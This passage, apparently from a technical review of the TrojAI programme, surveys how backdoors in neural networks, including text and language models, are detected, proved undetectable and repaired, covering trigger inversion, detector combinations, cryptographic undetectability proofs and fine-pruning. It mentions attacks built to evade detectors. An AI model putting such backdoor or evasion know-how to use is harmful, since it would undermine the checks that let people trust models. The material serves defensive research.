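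The object-detection rounds show more clearly how much the detector depends on its training models. The unsorted version had a ROC-AUC of 0.96 in round 10 but 0.52, about the same as guessing, in round 13. Reese and colleagues point out that round 10 used two network designs and a single data set, which favoured learned detectors, while round 13 used several data sets and more designs. The backdoors in round 13 were detectable, since the best competing detector scored 0.93.

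Changing the trigger seems to matter less than changing the model. In a controlled test on 400 networks that classify pictures of clothing, the sorted version reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99 even when the training models had one trigger and the test models another. It needed only 20 training models to exceed 0.95. But the test used only two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark, and two small network designs.

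One weight test needs no training models at all. If a trigger works on every class, the network has to accept a much wider range of features as the target than as any other label, and this tends to leave unusually large positive weights in the target's row of the last layer. The defender adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test for a single outlier:

Q = (largest sum − second largest)/(largest sum − smallest).

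For five labels with sums of 10, 11, 11.5, 12 and 20, Q is 8/10, or 0.8, which points to the last label. A source-specific backdoor may not produce such an outlier. The normal spread of the sums also varies between network designs. The University of California San Diego researchers who proposed the test therefore suggest setting the threshold from a collection of known models, so the test needs samples after all.

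Weight analysis is attractive because it is fast. A detector based on simple statistics, such as the mean and spread of each layer's weights, completed the Android round in about 12 minutes with a ROC-AUC of 0.99. In a comparison using the same data set and type of trigger, its accuracy fell as models grew. A backdoor may be harder to find among more weights, but larger networks also yield more statistics, so the detector needs more training models to avoid being misled by chance patterns. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

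### Image detectors on other rounds' models

To find out how specialised the detectors had become, the test team ran each detector submitted to rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two rounds. The task was the same in all three rounds, but the models differed. The test team had not used adversarial training in round 2, so many of those networks had natural trojans. In round 4, a network could have two triggers.

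The table summarises the results Reese and colleagues describe for the three strongest teams. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers included researchers from Purdue University, TrinitySRITrojAI was from the research institute SRI International, and ARM-UCSD was from the chip designer Arm and the University of California San Diego.

| Team | Detectors built for | On round 2 | On round 3 | On round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
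| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 2 | Good | Slightly useful | Poor |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 3 | Good in several cases | Good | Poor |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 4 | Good in some cases | Fair in some cases | Good |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | Round 2 | Good | Slightly useful | Slightly useful |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | Round 3 | Weak, but better than ARM-UCSD | Fairly good | Weak, but better than ARM-UCSD |
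| TrinitySRITrojAI | Round 4 | Poor | Poor | Good |
| ARM-UCSD | Round 3 | Poor | Good | Poor |

Reese and his co-authors consider the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers results a success for the programme, because the team's detectors worked on a wider range of models with each round. TrinitySRITrojAI's detectors worked on a narrower range over time, and its round 4 detectors did well only on round 4 models.

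The improvement was mostly on older models. By round 4, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers already had the training models from rounds 2 and 3, so running its detectors on those rounds did not test them on anything new. A buyer worried about a new attack needs a detector that works on later models, and no team's round 2 or round 3 detectors did well on round 4.

The test used cross-entropy, which may have exaggerated the failures. A detector whose scores all shift upwards on unfamiliar models can have a poor cross-entropy even if it still ranks backdoored models above clean ones. ROC-AUCs for the same runs would show how much of the loss was due to such shifts.

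In a separate analysis of round 4, the test team trained decision trees to imitate 14 of the best detectors, then measured how much each property of a model affected the results. Network design changed detection accuracy by an average of only 0.5 percentage points, and the background photographs changed it by 0.9. The share of training data containing the trigger changed it by 8.4 points, although Reese and colleagues contradict themselves on whether a larger share made detection harder or easier. For the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers detectors, having a single trigger changed accuracy by 8.1 points. If the same held across rounds, changes in the triggers would explain more of the poor results than changes in network design. But the analysis covered only about 300 models, while the settings allowed roughly 900 million combinations.

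The test team also checked for overfitting, in which a detector memorises its training models and fails on new ones of the same kind. This differs from overspecialisation, in which a detector handles those new models but fails on another round. In round 4, three early Perspecta-PurdueRutgers submissions scored very well on the public training models but poorly on the hidden test and holdout sets. The team's next version did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets, and it beat the round. Scores were not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to the test models.

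One detector for game-playing agents did carry over to a later round. SRI's researchers measured how strongly each part of an agent's input affected its choice of move and its estimate of future reward. Nearby lava made a clean agent less likely to move towards it, but this effect was missing in a backdoored agent. A detector trained on these measurements had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in round 14, where the trigger altered the numbers the agent received. It scored 0.98 without any adjustment in round 16, where the trigger was a cross of lava squares. Both backdoors disrupted the agent's response to lava, which the detector used to identify them. The two games were very similar, however, and a game without lava would be a harder test.

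### Making trigger inversion cheaper

Trigger inversion relies less on training models because it examines one suspect model at a time and produces a trigger the defender can test. Its main drawback is the computation needed to search every label, or every pair of labels.

K-Arm, from the Purdue group, runs a few steps of the trigger search for one label, then chooses which label to work on next. It favours labels whose recovered trigger is small or shrinking quickly, since a planted trigger is usually easier to find than an accidental one. It also makes some choices at random, so that it can still return to a label that started slowly.

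In one TrojAI network, the target label had the smallest trigger after the first round of the search, but in another, its trigger stayed larger than those of many other labels until the fifth round. Keeping only the labels with the smallest triggers after round one would have dropped the target label in the second network. K-Arm kept returning to that label because its trigger was shrinking. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, with slightly better accuracy.

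An unrestricted search often returns specks scattered over the picture, whereas a real patch is usually in one piece. SRI's TopoTrigger therefore penalises triggers made of many separate parts. It also repeats the search, with a penalty for finding the same trigger twice, to collect several candidates. A learned classifier then uses the candidates' shape, colour and success rate to predict whether the model has a backdoor. The classifier's accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models, so this form of inversion also depends on having sample models.

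### Telling natural trojans from planted ones

In TrojAI's round 2, natural trojans caused many false positives. Ex-Ray, also from Purdue, runs after another scanner has found a trigger and checks whether the trigger merely copies the ordinary difference between two classes.

Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes a network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. Ex-Ray takes the network's activations at one layer for clean pictures of both signs, and looks for the smallest set of neurons, S, that meets two conditions:

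- Giving a stop sign the speed-limit sign's activations at S makes the network answer "speed limit".
- Giving a speed-limit sign the stop sign's activations at S makes it answer "stop".

S therefore represents what the network uses to tell the two signs apart, such as colour and shape. Ex-Ray repeats the procedure with plain stop signs and stop signs with the patch to get a second set, S′. If S and S′ overlap a lot, the patch works by imitating a speed-limit sign, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If the patch is a yellow square and neither sign is yellow, the two sets should overlap little, and Ex-Ray keeps the warning.

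Reese and colleagues report that adding this check improved accuracy by 17% to 41% for ABS, 25% for Neural Cleanse and 2% to 15% for a scanner from SRI.

*EX-RAY* (2021) describes two kinds of failure. In one clean model, two signs looked so alike that a small, arbitrary change was enough to make the model classify one as the other. The change didn't resemble any real difference between the signs, so Ex-Ray didn't classify it as natural. In a backdoored model, the signs differed mainly in border colour, red on one and white on the other, and the planted trigger was a red polygon. Ex-Ray classified the trigger as a natural feature and the model as clean. An attacker could choose such a trigger on purpose.

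Reese and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit a natural trojan in the same way as a planted trigger. A buyer checking whether the supplier is honest needs to tell the two apart, but one who is about to put the model in a car may want to fix both. The programme's methods can help find such flaws even in models that nobody tampered with.

### Searching for words

Inversion on images makes many small changes to pixel values. This doesn't work directly on text, because there is no word one hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". To reuse the method, researchers had to find a way to move gradually from one word to another.

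PICCOLO, from Purdue, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary. It also uses matrix multiplications in place of the step that splits text into pieces, so that the probabilities can change smoothly. It then adjusts the probabilities until the model gives the wrong answer on a set of sample sentences. The words that end up with the highest probabilities are likely parts of the trigger.

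PICCOLO looks for individual words from the trigger phrase instead of the whole phrase, whose length is unknown. Because these words may not activate the backdoor by themselves, it tests whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them, as backdoored models tend to do with words from their triggers. Its ROC-AUC was around 0.9 on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, and it took first place in rounds 6 and 7 of the TrojAI competition.

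DBS, another text method, deals with a problem in this kind of search. A mixture of 40% "cat", 35% "dog" and 25% "tree" may fool the model, but nobody can type it. The search needs to end with nearly all the weight on one token, meaning a word or piece of a word. DBS gives each token i a score zᵢ and calculates its weight as

wᵢ = e^(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/τ),

where τ is the temperature. With three tokens scoring 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.2, the first token has a weight of more than 0.99.

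A search that starts at a low temperature settles on a token before comparing many, and often gets stuck on one that barely works. DBS gradually lowers the temperature during the search to narrow the range of candidates. In tests on 1,584 TrojAI models from rounds 6 to 8 and 120 models with stealthier attacks, it was up to 43.4% more accurate than the weakest of four rival methods and up to 12.2% more accurate than the strongest.

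Some models take both a picture and a question, and an attacker can split the trigger between them so that the backdoor works only when both parts are present. Searching for a trigger in pictures alone or words alone finds nothing. SRI's TIJO searches for both parts at once. It looks for the visual part in the features that the model extracts from each object in the picture, because a fixed processing step separates the pixels from the rest of the model. In a test outside the competition, TIJO raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

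### Searching for triggers in object detectors

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, but an object detector evaluates many boxes and gives each a label and a confidence. A trigger might affect any box, so a search for the trigger has to cover combinations of the original class, the target class and the box. Existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model in round 10, which was 300 times the time limit.

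Purdue's ODSCAN reduced this to a few hundred seconds. It first selects the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in an attack. For each pair, it places a candidate patch near an object and spends a few steps trying to change all the boxes to the target class. It then continues with only the boxes that respond most strongly, repeating this selection as it searches. It also restricts the patch to polygons, whose shape the search can adjust, because an attacker can stick a patch on a real object but can't easily recolour a whole street.

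ODSCAN's last step is to decide whether the recovered patch is a planted trigger. It uses both the patch's success rate and the model's confidence in the affected boxes, because success rates for clean and backdoored models can overlap. Patches computed for clean object detectors can work on more than half of the pictures, while those ODSCAN recovers from backdoored models often work on only 50% to 70%.

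ODSCAN had an average accuracy of 0.94 on 594 models from the two object-detection rounds, 304 clean and 290 backdoored. Six scanners adapted from image classification averaged 0.61, but ODSCAN's designers did the adapting, and someone trying harder might have got better results from the older methods. On the leaderboard, which is more independent evidence, ODSCAN came first in round 13 with a ROC-AUC of 0.93 and second in round 10, behind a customised version of itself.

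### Scores across the domains

Reese and colleagues list results for inversion-based methods in 17 rounds, from which the table gives a selection.

| Round | Team | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, August 2020 | Purdue | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Traffic signs, August 2020 | Indiana University Bloomington | 0.71 | 6.19 |
| Positive or negative text, March 2021 | Indiana University Bloomington | 0.95 | 0.31 |
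| Question answering, September 2021 | Purdue | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | Purdue | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Lava grid, August 2023 | SRI | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | SRI | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | SRI | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The two detectors with a ROC-AUC of 0.71 ranked models equally well, but one had a cross-entropy almost ten times the other's. A score of 6.19 is possible only if the detector was nearly certain and wrong on many models. If it gave only yes-or-no answers, and half of the models were backdoored, a ROC-AUC of 0.71 would mean it was wrong on 29% of them. To average 6.19, it must have given the right answer a probability of less than one in a billion each time it was wrong. Reporting each "yes" as a 0.71 probability of a backdoor and each "no" as 0.29 would have lowered the cross-entropy to about 0.60.

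SRI's detector for network traffic did not have this problem, but its cross-entropy of 0.65 was barely better than giving every model a probability of 0.5. The statistics-based weight detector scored a similar ROC-AUC of 0.72 in that round. With only 48 test models, chance could easily shift such figures by 0.07 either way, but both are well below the scores for PDFs and Android apps.

The list overstates how well inversion worked overall, because it includes only rounds in which the method gave acceptable results. Some of its entries may not involve inversion. SRI's detector for game-playing agents, which Reese and colleagues discuss in the same chapter, doesn't reconstruct a trigger. Researchers in the programme also designed an attack, GRASP, that evades gradient-based inversion methods.

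Purdue's ROC-AUC was between 0.90 and 0.96 in every listed round from June 2020 to February 2023. But the group used different tools for images, text and object detection, and building each one took a new research project. Reese and colleagues conclude that techniques that work in one domain often fail in another, and that even when the general idea carried over, teams had to do significant work to adapt it. A company should therefore not expect a scanner bought for image classifiers to work on its malware filter.

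### Combining detectors

Many of the competition's detectors had scored the same hidden models, so the test team could study combinations of detectors without rerunning them. For each of the first nine rounds, the team trained a second model to combine the probabilities from the best submissions. It tried both LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops inputs that add little, and a support vector machine, which can also combine inputs in non-linear ways.

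The table compares the better of the two combinations with the best single detector. The figures are cross-entropies, so lower is better.

| Round | Test: single | Test: combined | Holdout: single | Holdout: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.189 | 0.225 | 0.221 |
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.266 | 0.383 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 0.299 | 0.165 | 0.293 | 0.171 |
| 4 | 0.322 | 0.156 | 0.318 | 0.247 |
| 5 | 0.252 | 0.087 | 0.241 | 0.152 |
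| 6 | 0.255 | 0.166 | 0.296 | 0.337 |
| 7 | 0.297 | 0.180 | 0.322 | 0.188 |
| 8 | 0.307 | 0.253 | 0.399 | 0.483 |
| 9 | 0.326 | 0.304 | 0.391 | 0.487 |

A combination of detectors did best in all nine rounds on the test models but in only five on the holdout models. The count is still five if one chooses both the combination and the single detector by their test scores, as a user would have to. On the holdout models, the LASSO combination scored 0.716 in round 2 and the support vector machine combination scored 0.701 in round 8, both worse than answering 0.5 every time.

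The cross-entropy of the best single detectors changed by an average of 14% between the test and holdout models, compared with 51% for the combination built with LASSO and 60% for the one built with a support vector machine. The combinations had probably overfit to quirks of the test models, as some of the detectors themselves had.

Combining detectors also helps less when they make the same mistakes. The probabilities from two submissions had an average correlation of 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. Some of that correlation arose because successive versions from the same team counted as separate detectors. Two scanners built by different groups on different principles might agree less, in which case a buyer would learn more from running both.

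## What can be proved about detection, from 2022

The TrojAI rounds measured how well particular detectors did on particular models, but they couldn't show whether a better detector could catch every backdoor. From 2022, several groups tried to answer that question with proofs. Their results rule out a detector that works in all circumstances, but some also give conditions under which detection is certain to succeed.

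### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. The change can differ from one application to the next, so there is no fixed trigger to look for.

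They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one without the key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The proofs cover two kinds of observer:

- A black-box observer can run the classifier but not look inside it. Any classifier can have a backdoor that this observer cannot detect, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The observer cannot find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ.
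- A white-box observer also has the weights, the architecture and the training data. Here the proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about groups hidden in random graphs. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

The results also limit what a buyer can certify. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that no small change to an input can fool. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that method, someone can produce a classifier that looks just as robust but has an adversarial example for every input.

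The white-box result covers only networks with one hidden layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. Ordinary networks learn their weights from data, and nobody can describe exactly which weights honest training is likely to produce. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) identifies such a description as the missing step in a proof for modern networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) claims a proof for pre-trained image classifiers, but the clean models in its comparison are copies with random noise added to the weights.

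Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out another weakness of the 2022 work. In one of that work's white-box examples, the backdoor is hidden but gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work better than those the key provides.

Their own result covers deep networks and holds even against an observer with unlimited computing power. It concerns the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.02, an observer given one or the other by coin toss can guess which kind it is correctly at most 51% of the time.

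The distance is small because all honestly trained networks of this type also contain pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output. The dishonest trainer just knows how to find such pairs. An observer with unlimited time could find one too, but that would not prove that the trainer was dishonest.

This result also leaves open whether backdoors in ordinary classifiers can be detected. It requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor also makes the network respond similarly to two different inputs, instead of assigning triggered inputs a chosen label.

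### When a trigger is also a feature

Some limits on detection don't depend on cryptography. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) treated detection as a statistical test in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They proved that no test works against every attacker without information about the attacker, unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They add that this doesn't rule out detection in specific scenarios.

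Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on the result tended to label other pictures "cat" when they added a hat. Someone checking the training data could not tell from the data alone that an attacker was involved, because it looks like a collection in which some cats happen to wear hats.

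An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball". Like the antlers that ABS found in CIFAR-10 networks, the ball works as a trigger even though nobody planted it.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned examples stand apart in feature space, and Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger. Another defence assumes that learning the poisoned examples doesn't help a network with the clean ones, but this is false for some clean-label attacks. A fourth approach relies on features that each appear in more images than the attacker can poison, which is unrealistic for many data sets because networks also need rare features to perform well.

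They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To measure strength, let g(k) be a network's average performance on examples with the feature when exactly k of its training examples contain it. The strength of the feature is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

For example, if networks give the training label a probability of 0.40 when their training data includes 20 pictures with a red square and 0.43 when it includes 21, the square's strength at k = 20 is 0.03. To estimate such values, Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed their labels, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. Their practical detector uses an approximation that needs less computation, and removes the examples that contain the strongest feature. They report that it worked on a range of standard attacks.

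They justify the assumption by arguing that if a natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead and get a more effective backdoor. In that case, a defender would have no reason to flag the trigger first.

This argument helps a defender decide which feature to flag, but not whether to flag any, because clean data also has a strongest feature. The paper's own example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, since accuracy on that breed rises quickly with each extra picture. Removing those pictures would make the network worse without removing an attack.

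### A game between attacker and defender

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied filters that check inputs at run time, partly because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that inspecting a model alone can fail. Christiano and colleagues describe detection as a game about a class F of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all those a certain type of model can compute.

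1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. One input, x*, is drawn at random from the distribution to serve as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and has to say which.

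The defender can examine the function completely. The trigger is a whole input, such as one particular photograph, rather than a patch that works on many photographs.

The random choice in step 2 is essential. Suppose every function in F outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. In both cases, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess.

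The main theorem uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of outputs. Functions that output 1 when a number exceeds some threshold, and 0 otherwise, have a VC dimension of 1. The threshold can be chosen to give any single number either output, but no threshold gives 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger.

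If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). If ε is too large, the defender can do no better than guess.

To reach this level, the defender collects a sample of the function's answers on random inputs and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. Because f* and f agree almost everywhere, the sample will probably contain only answers that f would also give. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes the majority prediction, and raises an alarm if it differs from the function's actual answer.

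Based on the figures in the proof, the chance of losing is at most about 15·VC(F)·ε. With a VC dimension of 100, this bound is 0.15% when ε is one in a million, but when ε is one in a thousand it is above 1 and therefore guarantees nothing.

Large neural networks have very large VC dimensions, so the guarantee covers only backdoors that change very few answers. The yellow-square backdoor of Gu and colleagues lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs by 5.4 points, so it changed at least 5.4% of the answers on those signs, too many for the theorem to give useful assurance. But the theorem describes the worst case for a whole class, and a particular backdoor may be much easier to catch.

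The strategy behind the theorem can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from random examples, that class also has an efficient defence. The converse is false, because some classes are easier to defend than to learn.

Decision trees are one case where defence can be faster than learning. In a decision tree, the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about an input lead to a leaf, which holds the output. On uniformly random inputs, a leaf 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million, and 1,000 such leaves together receive about 0.1%. An attacker who may change only a tiny share of outputs has to place the trigger on a deep leaf. The defender can therefore run the tree once on an input and raise an alarm if the leaf it reaches is unusually deep.

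Polynomial-size Boolean circuits are at the other extreme, a class broad enough to include almost any practical computation. Christiano and colleagues proved that this class has no efficient defence if certain cryptographic tools exist, including a way to scramble any two programs with the same behaviour so that nobody can efficiently tell which is which. This doesn't show that defence fails for networks trained in the ordinary way, which are unlikely to resemble scrambled programs. It is still unknown whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits.

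### Limits on what poisoning can hide

Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoning the training data could not produce an undetectable backdoor, because spectral methods can often expose the poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit for triggers defined by a rule, such as a writing style, instead of a single phrase. The defender needs to recover the rule to stop such a backdoor, because an attacker can always write new examples to replace any that are blocked.

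Kaneko proved that an attacker cannot make the rule as hard to recover as a cryptographic key if information about the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The attacker's training procedure has to learn the rule from those examples, and it fails if the rule is too hard to learn. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises the trigger about as well as the attacker's does.

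He tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the secret rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The proof doesn't help a buyer find out whether a model has a backdoor. It assumes the defender already has labelled examples with and without the trigger, perhaps from an earlier attack. It also excludes attackers who edit the weights or control the random numbers used in training, as in the undetectable backdoors of 2022.

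### A detector with a guarantee

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) took the opposite approach in *CBD* (certified backdoor detector) and looked for backdoors that a detector is certain to find. CBD requires a finished model and a small set of clean images. It relies on the fact that many triggers change the image only a little and still work after random noise is added.

If a slightly altered image reliably gets the target label even with noise added, some noisy versions of the original image will probably get that label too. CBD measures this with a statistic called the local dominant probability. The defender takes one image from each class, makes many noisy copies of each, and records how often the model gives each label. The defender then averages each label's frequency across the images, and the statistic is the highest average.

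Suppose the road-sign network has a faint trigger that makes it answer "speed limit". The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Image with noise added | Stop | Speed limit | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Speed-limit sign | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Warning sign | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

The local dominant probability is 0.57. In a clean network, each image would mostly keep its own label, and the statistic would be close to ⅓.

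To set a threshold, the defender trains up to 100 clean "shadow" models on the clean images and calculates the statistic for each. With 100 shadow models, a suspect model triggers an alarm at the usual 5% significance level if it scores higher than at least 95 of them. Shadow models trained on little data sometimes score unusually high, so the defender can treat the top 20 as outliers. The suspect model then triggers an alarm if it scores higher than at least 76 of the 100.

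Detection is guaranteed if

r < σ·(Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)).

Here r is the size of the trigger, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and s is the threshold from the shadow models. The trigger's robustness, π, is the lowest chance, across the test images, that a triggered image still gets the target label after noise is added. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the value that a standard normal variable falls below with that probability.

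With σ = 1 and s = 0.5, a trigger is guaranteed to be caught if r is below 1.28 when π = 0.9, or below 0.25 when π = 0.6. Because π depends on the least robust case, there is no guarantee of catching a source-specific trigger that fails on one of the test images.

A buyer doesn't know r or π, so they can't use the condition to tell in advance whether CBD will catch a particular attack. But if CBD passes a model, the buyer can rule out every backdoor that meets the condition. Backdoors that are undetectable in Goldwasser and colleagues' sense can't meet the condition, because CBD would then find them efficiently.

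Xiang and colleagues first tested CBD on 50 backdoored models for each of four image datasets. The triggers were random patterns with r no greater than 0.75. The table shows the best results over a range of settings.

| Image collection | Detection guaranteed | Detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| House numbers | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
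| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% |

The guarantee covered fewer of the common triggers from earlier research. The next table gives detection rates for 20 models of each kind, with the guaranteed share in brackets.

| Trigger | German traffic signs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets square | 90% (15%) | 95% (65%) | 75% (25%) |
| Chessboard pattern | 95% (85%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
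| Blended image | 95% (35%) | 90% (80%) | 60% (40%) |

The BadNets square covers few pixels but changes them a lot. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a 3 × 3 square from black to white in all three colour channels gives r = √27, or about 5.2. So a trigger can be small by Neural Cleanse's measure but large by CBD's.

CBD detected 89% of these backdoored models on average, compared with 68% for Neural Cleanse, but it also flagged 25% of the clean CIFAR-10 models. Xiang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the false positive rate, assuming that shadow models tend to score at least as high as well-trained clean models. When CBD treats 20% of shadow models as outliers, this limit approaches 24% as the number of shadow models grows. Reducing false alarms requires a stricter threshold, which also weakens the detection guarantee.

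CBD doesn't cover attacks with several triggers or targets, and it misses WaNet, whose warping doesn't survive noise well. Defenders can exploit that weakness at run time. When Xiang and colleagues classified many noisy copies of each input and took a majority vote, WaNet's attack success rate fell quickly with little loss of clean accuracy.

### What makes a backdoor easier to detect

In *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for a measure of detectability that doesn't depend on any one detector. They compared the tasks that a clean model and a backdoored model learn. Each task is a distribution of inputs and labels, and the backdoored one includes stop signs that have a yellow square and are labeled "speed limit". The total variation distance d between the two distributions should be larger for backdoors that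 are easier to detect.

Reese and colleagues give bounds on this distance in the TrojAI report:

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ)·P ≤ d ≤ (β/Z)·P.

- P is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work if someone added it.
- β compares how often triggered inputs occur in the backdoored task with how often their clean originals occur in ordinary use. One stop sign with a yellow square for every ten plain ones gives β = 0.1.
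- κ is P divided by the share of ordinary inputs that already contain the trigger, so it is large for a rare trigger.
- Δ measures how much the two tasks differ in their answers on triggered inputs, from 0 to 1.
- Z equals 1 − P/κ + βP and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The bounds hold when κβ is at least 1, which means that triggered inputs are at least as common in the backdoored task as in ordinary use.

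Suppose a third of all signs are stop signs, yellow squares almost never occur naturally, and β is 0.1. If the trigger works only on stop signs, P is ⅓ and d is about 0.032. If it also works on warning signs, P is ⅔ and d is about 0.063. By this measure, the source-specific backdoor is about half as far from the clean task as the one that works on both kinds of sign.

A trigger that occurs naturally can reduce the distance further. If one ordinary sign in 60 is a stop sign that already has the trigger, κ is 20. With Δ = 0.5, the distance for the source-specific backdoor is then between about 0.024 and 0.033.

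Real backdoors also respond to inputs that the attacker didn't intend. Reese and colleagues explain that P is larger if slight variations of the trigger also work, and that unintended changes to answers on clean inputs increase β. Both make the backdoor easier to detect. CBD's guarantee also favours the detection of robust triggers. An attacker who wants a sticker to work in different light and from different angles therefore has to accept a higher risk of detection.

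Tang and colleagues tested the idea with six detectors on four data sets and found that backdoors with a larger distance were generally easier to detect. Most earlier attacks designed for stealth reduced the distance only slightly, because they failed to make both the inputs and the answers resemble those of the clean task. The researchers also built an attack that limits the distance directly, and it evaded the detectors better than the earlier attacks did.

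The distance can't predict how well a particular detector will work, because the formula doesn't include the trigger's form. A small patch and a photo filter could have the same values of P, β, κ and Δ, and so the same bounds. But in tests by Cheng and colleagues, Neural Cleanse did far better on patches that worked on all classes than on filters.

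## Removing backdoors from classifiers, from 2018

If a company finds a backdoor in its road-sign classifier and has no replacement, it can repair the model so that the trigger stops working and ordinary signs still get the right labels. Some repairs start from a trigger that the defender has recovered by trigger inversion. Blind repairs don't need a trigger, and the defender can use them without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

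### Unlearning a recovered trigger

Neural Cleanse includes a repair step that Wang and colleagues called unlearning. The search gives the defender a mask and a pattern that send clean images to the target label. The defender adds them to some clean images, keeps the correct labels, and trains the network a little further. The road-sign network would then see stop signs that carry the recovered patch and the label "stop". If x is a clean image with label y, and x′ is the same image with the recovered trigger, the training lowers

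ℓ(y, f(x)) + ℓ(y, f(x′)).

The first term keeps the network accurate on ordinary images, and the second breaks the link between the trigger and the target. Reese and colleagues also describe a version without retraining, in which the defender removes the neurons that the recovered trigger activates.

Both repairs depend on the search, which may find only one of several triggers. The search can also return a pattern that activates the backdoor but isn't the attacker's trigger, as it did for the Trojaning Attack, and a network that has learned to ignore that pattern may still respond to the attacker's. Results can also vary by attack. FeatureRE's repair worked on WaNet but not on BadNets.

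### Fine-pruning

The simplest blind repair is fine-tuning, or training the network a little further on clean images. Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg explained in *Fine-Pruning* (2018) why this often fails. Some neurons in a backdoored network respond to the trigger and output zero on clean images. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training image activates it, so training on clean images leaves these neurons unchanged.

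Liu and his co-authors therefore removed the inactive neurons first. Fine-pruning has four steps:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measure clean accuracy after each removal.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune what remains on clean images.

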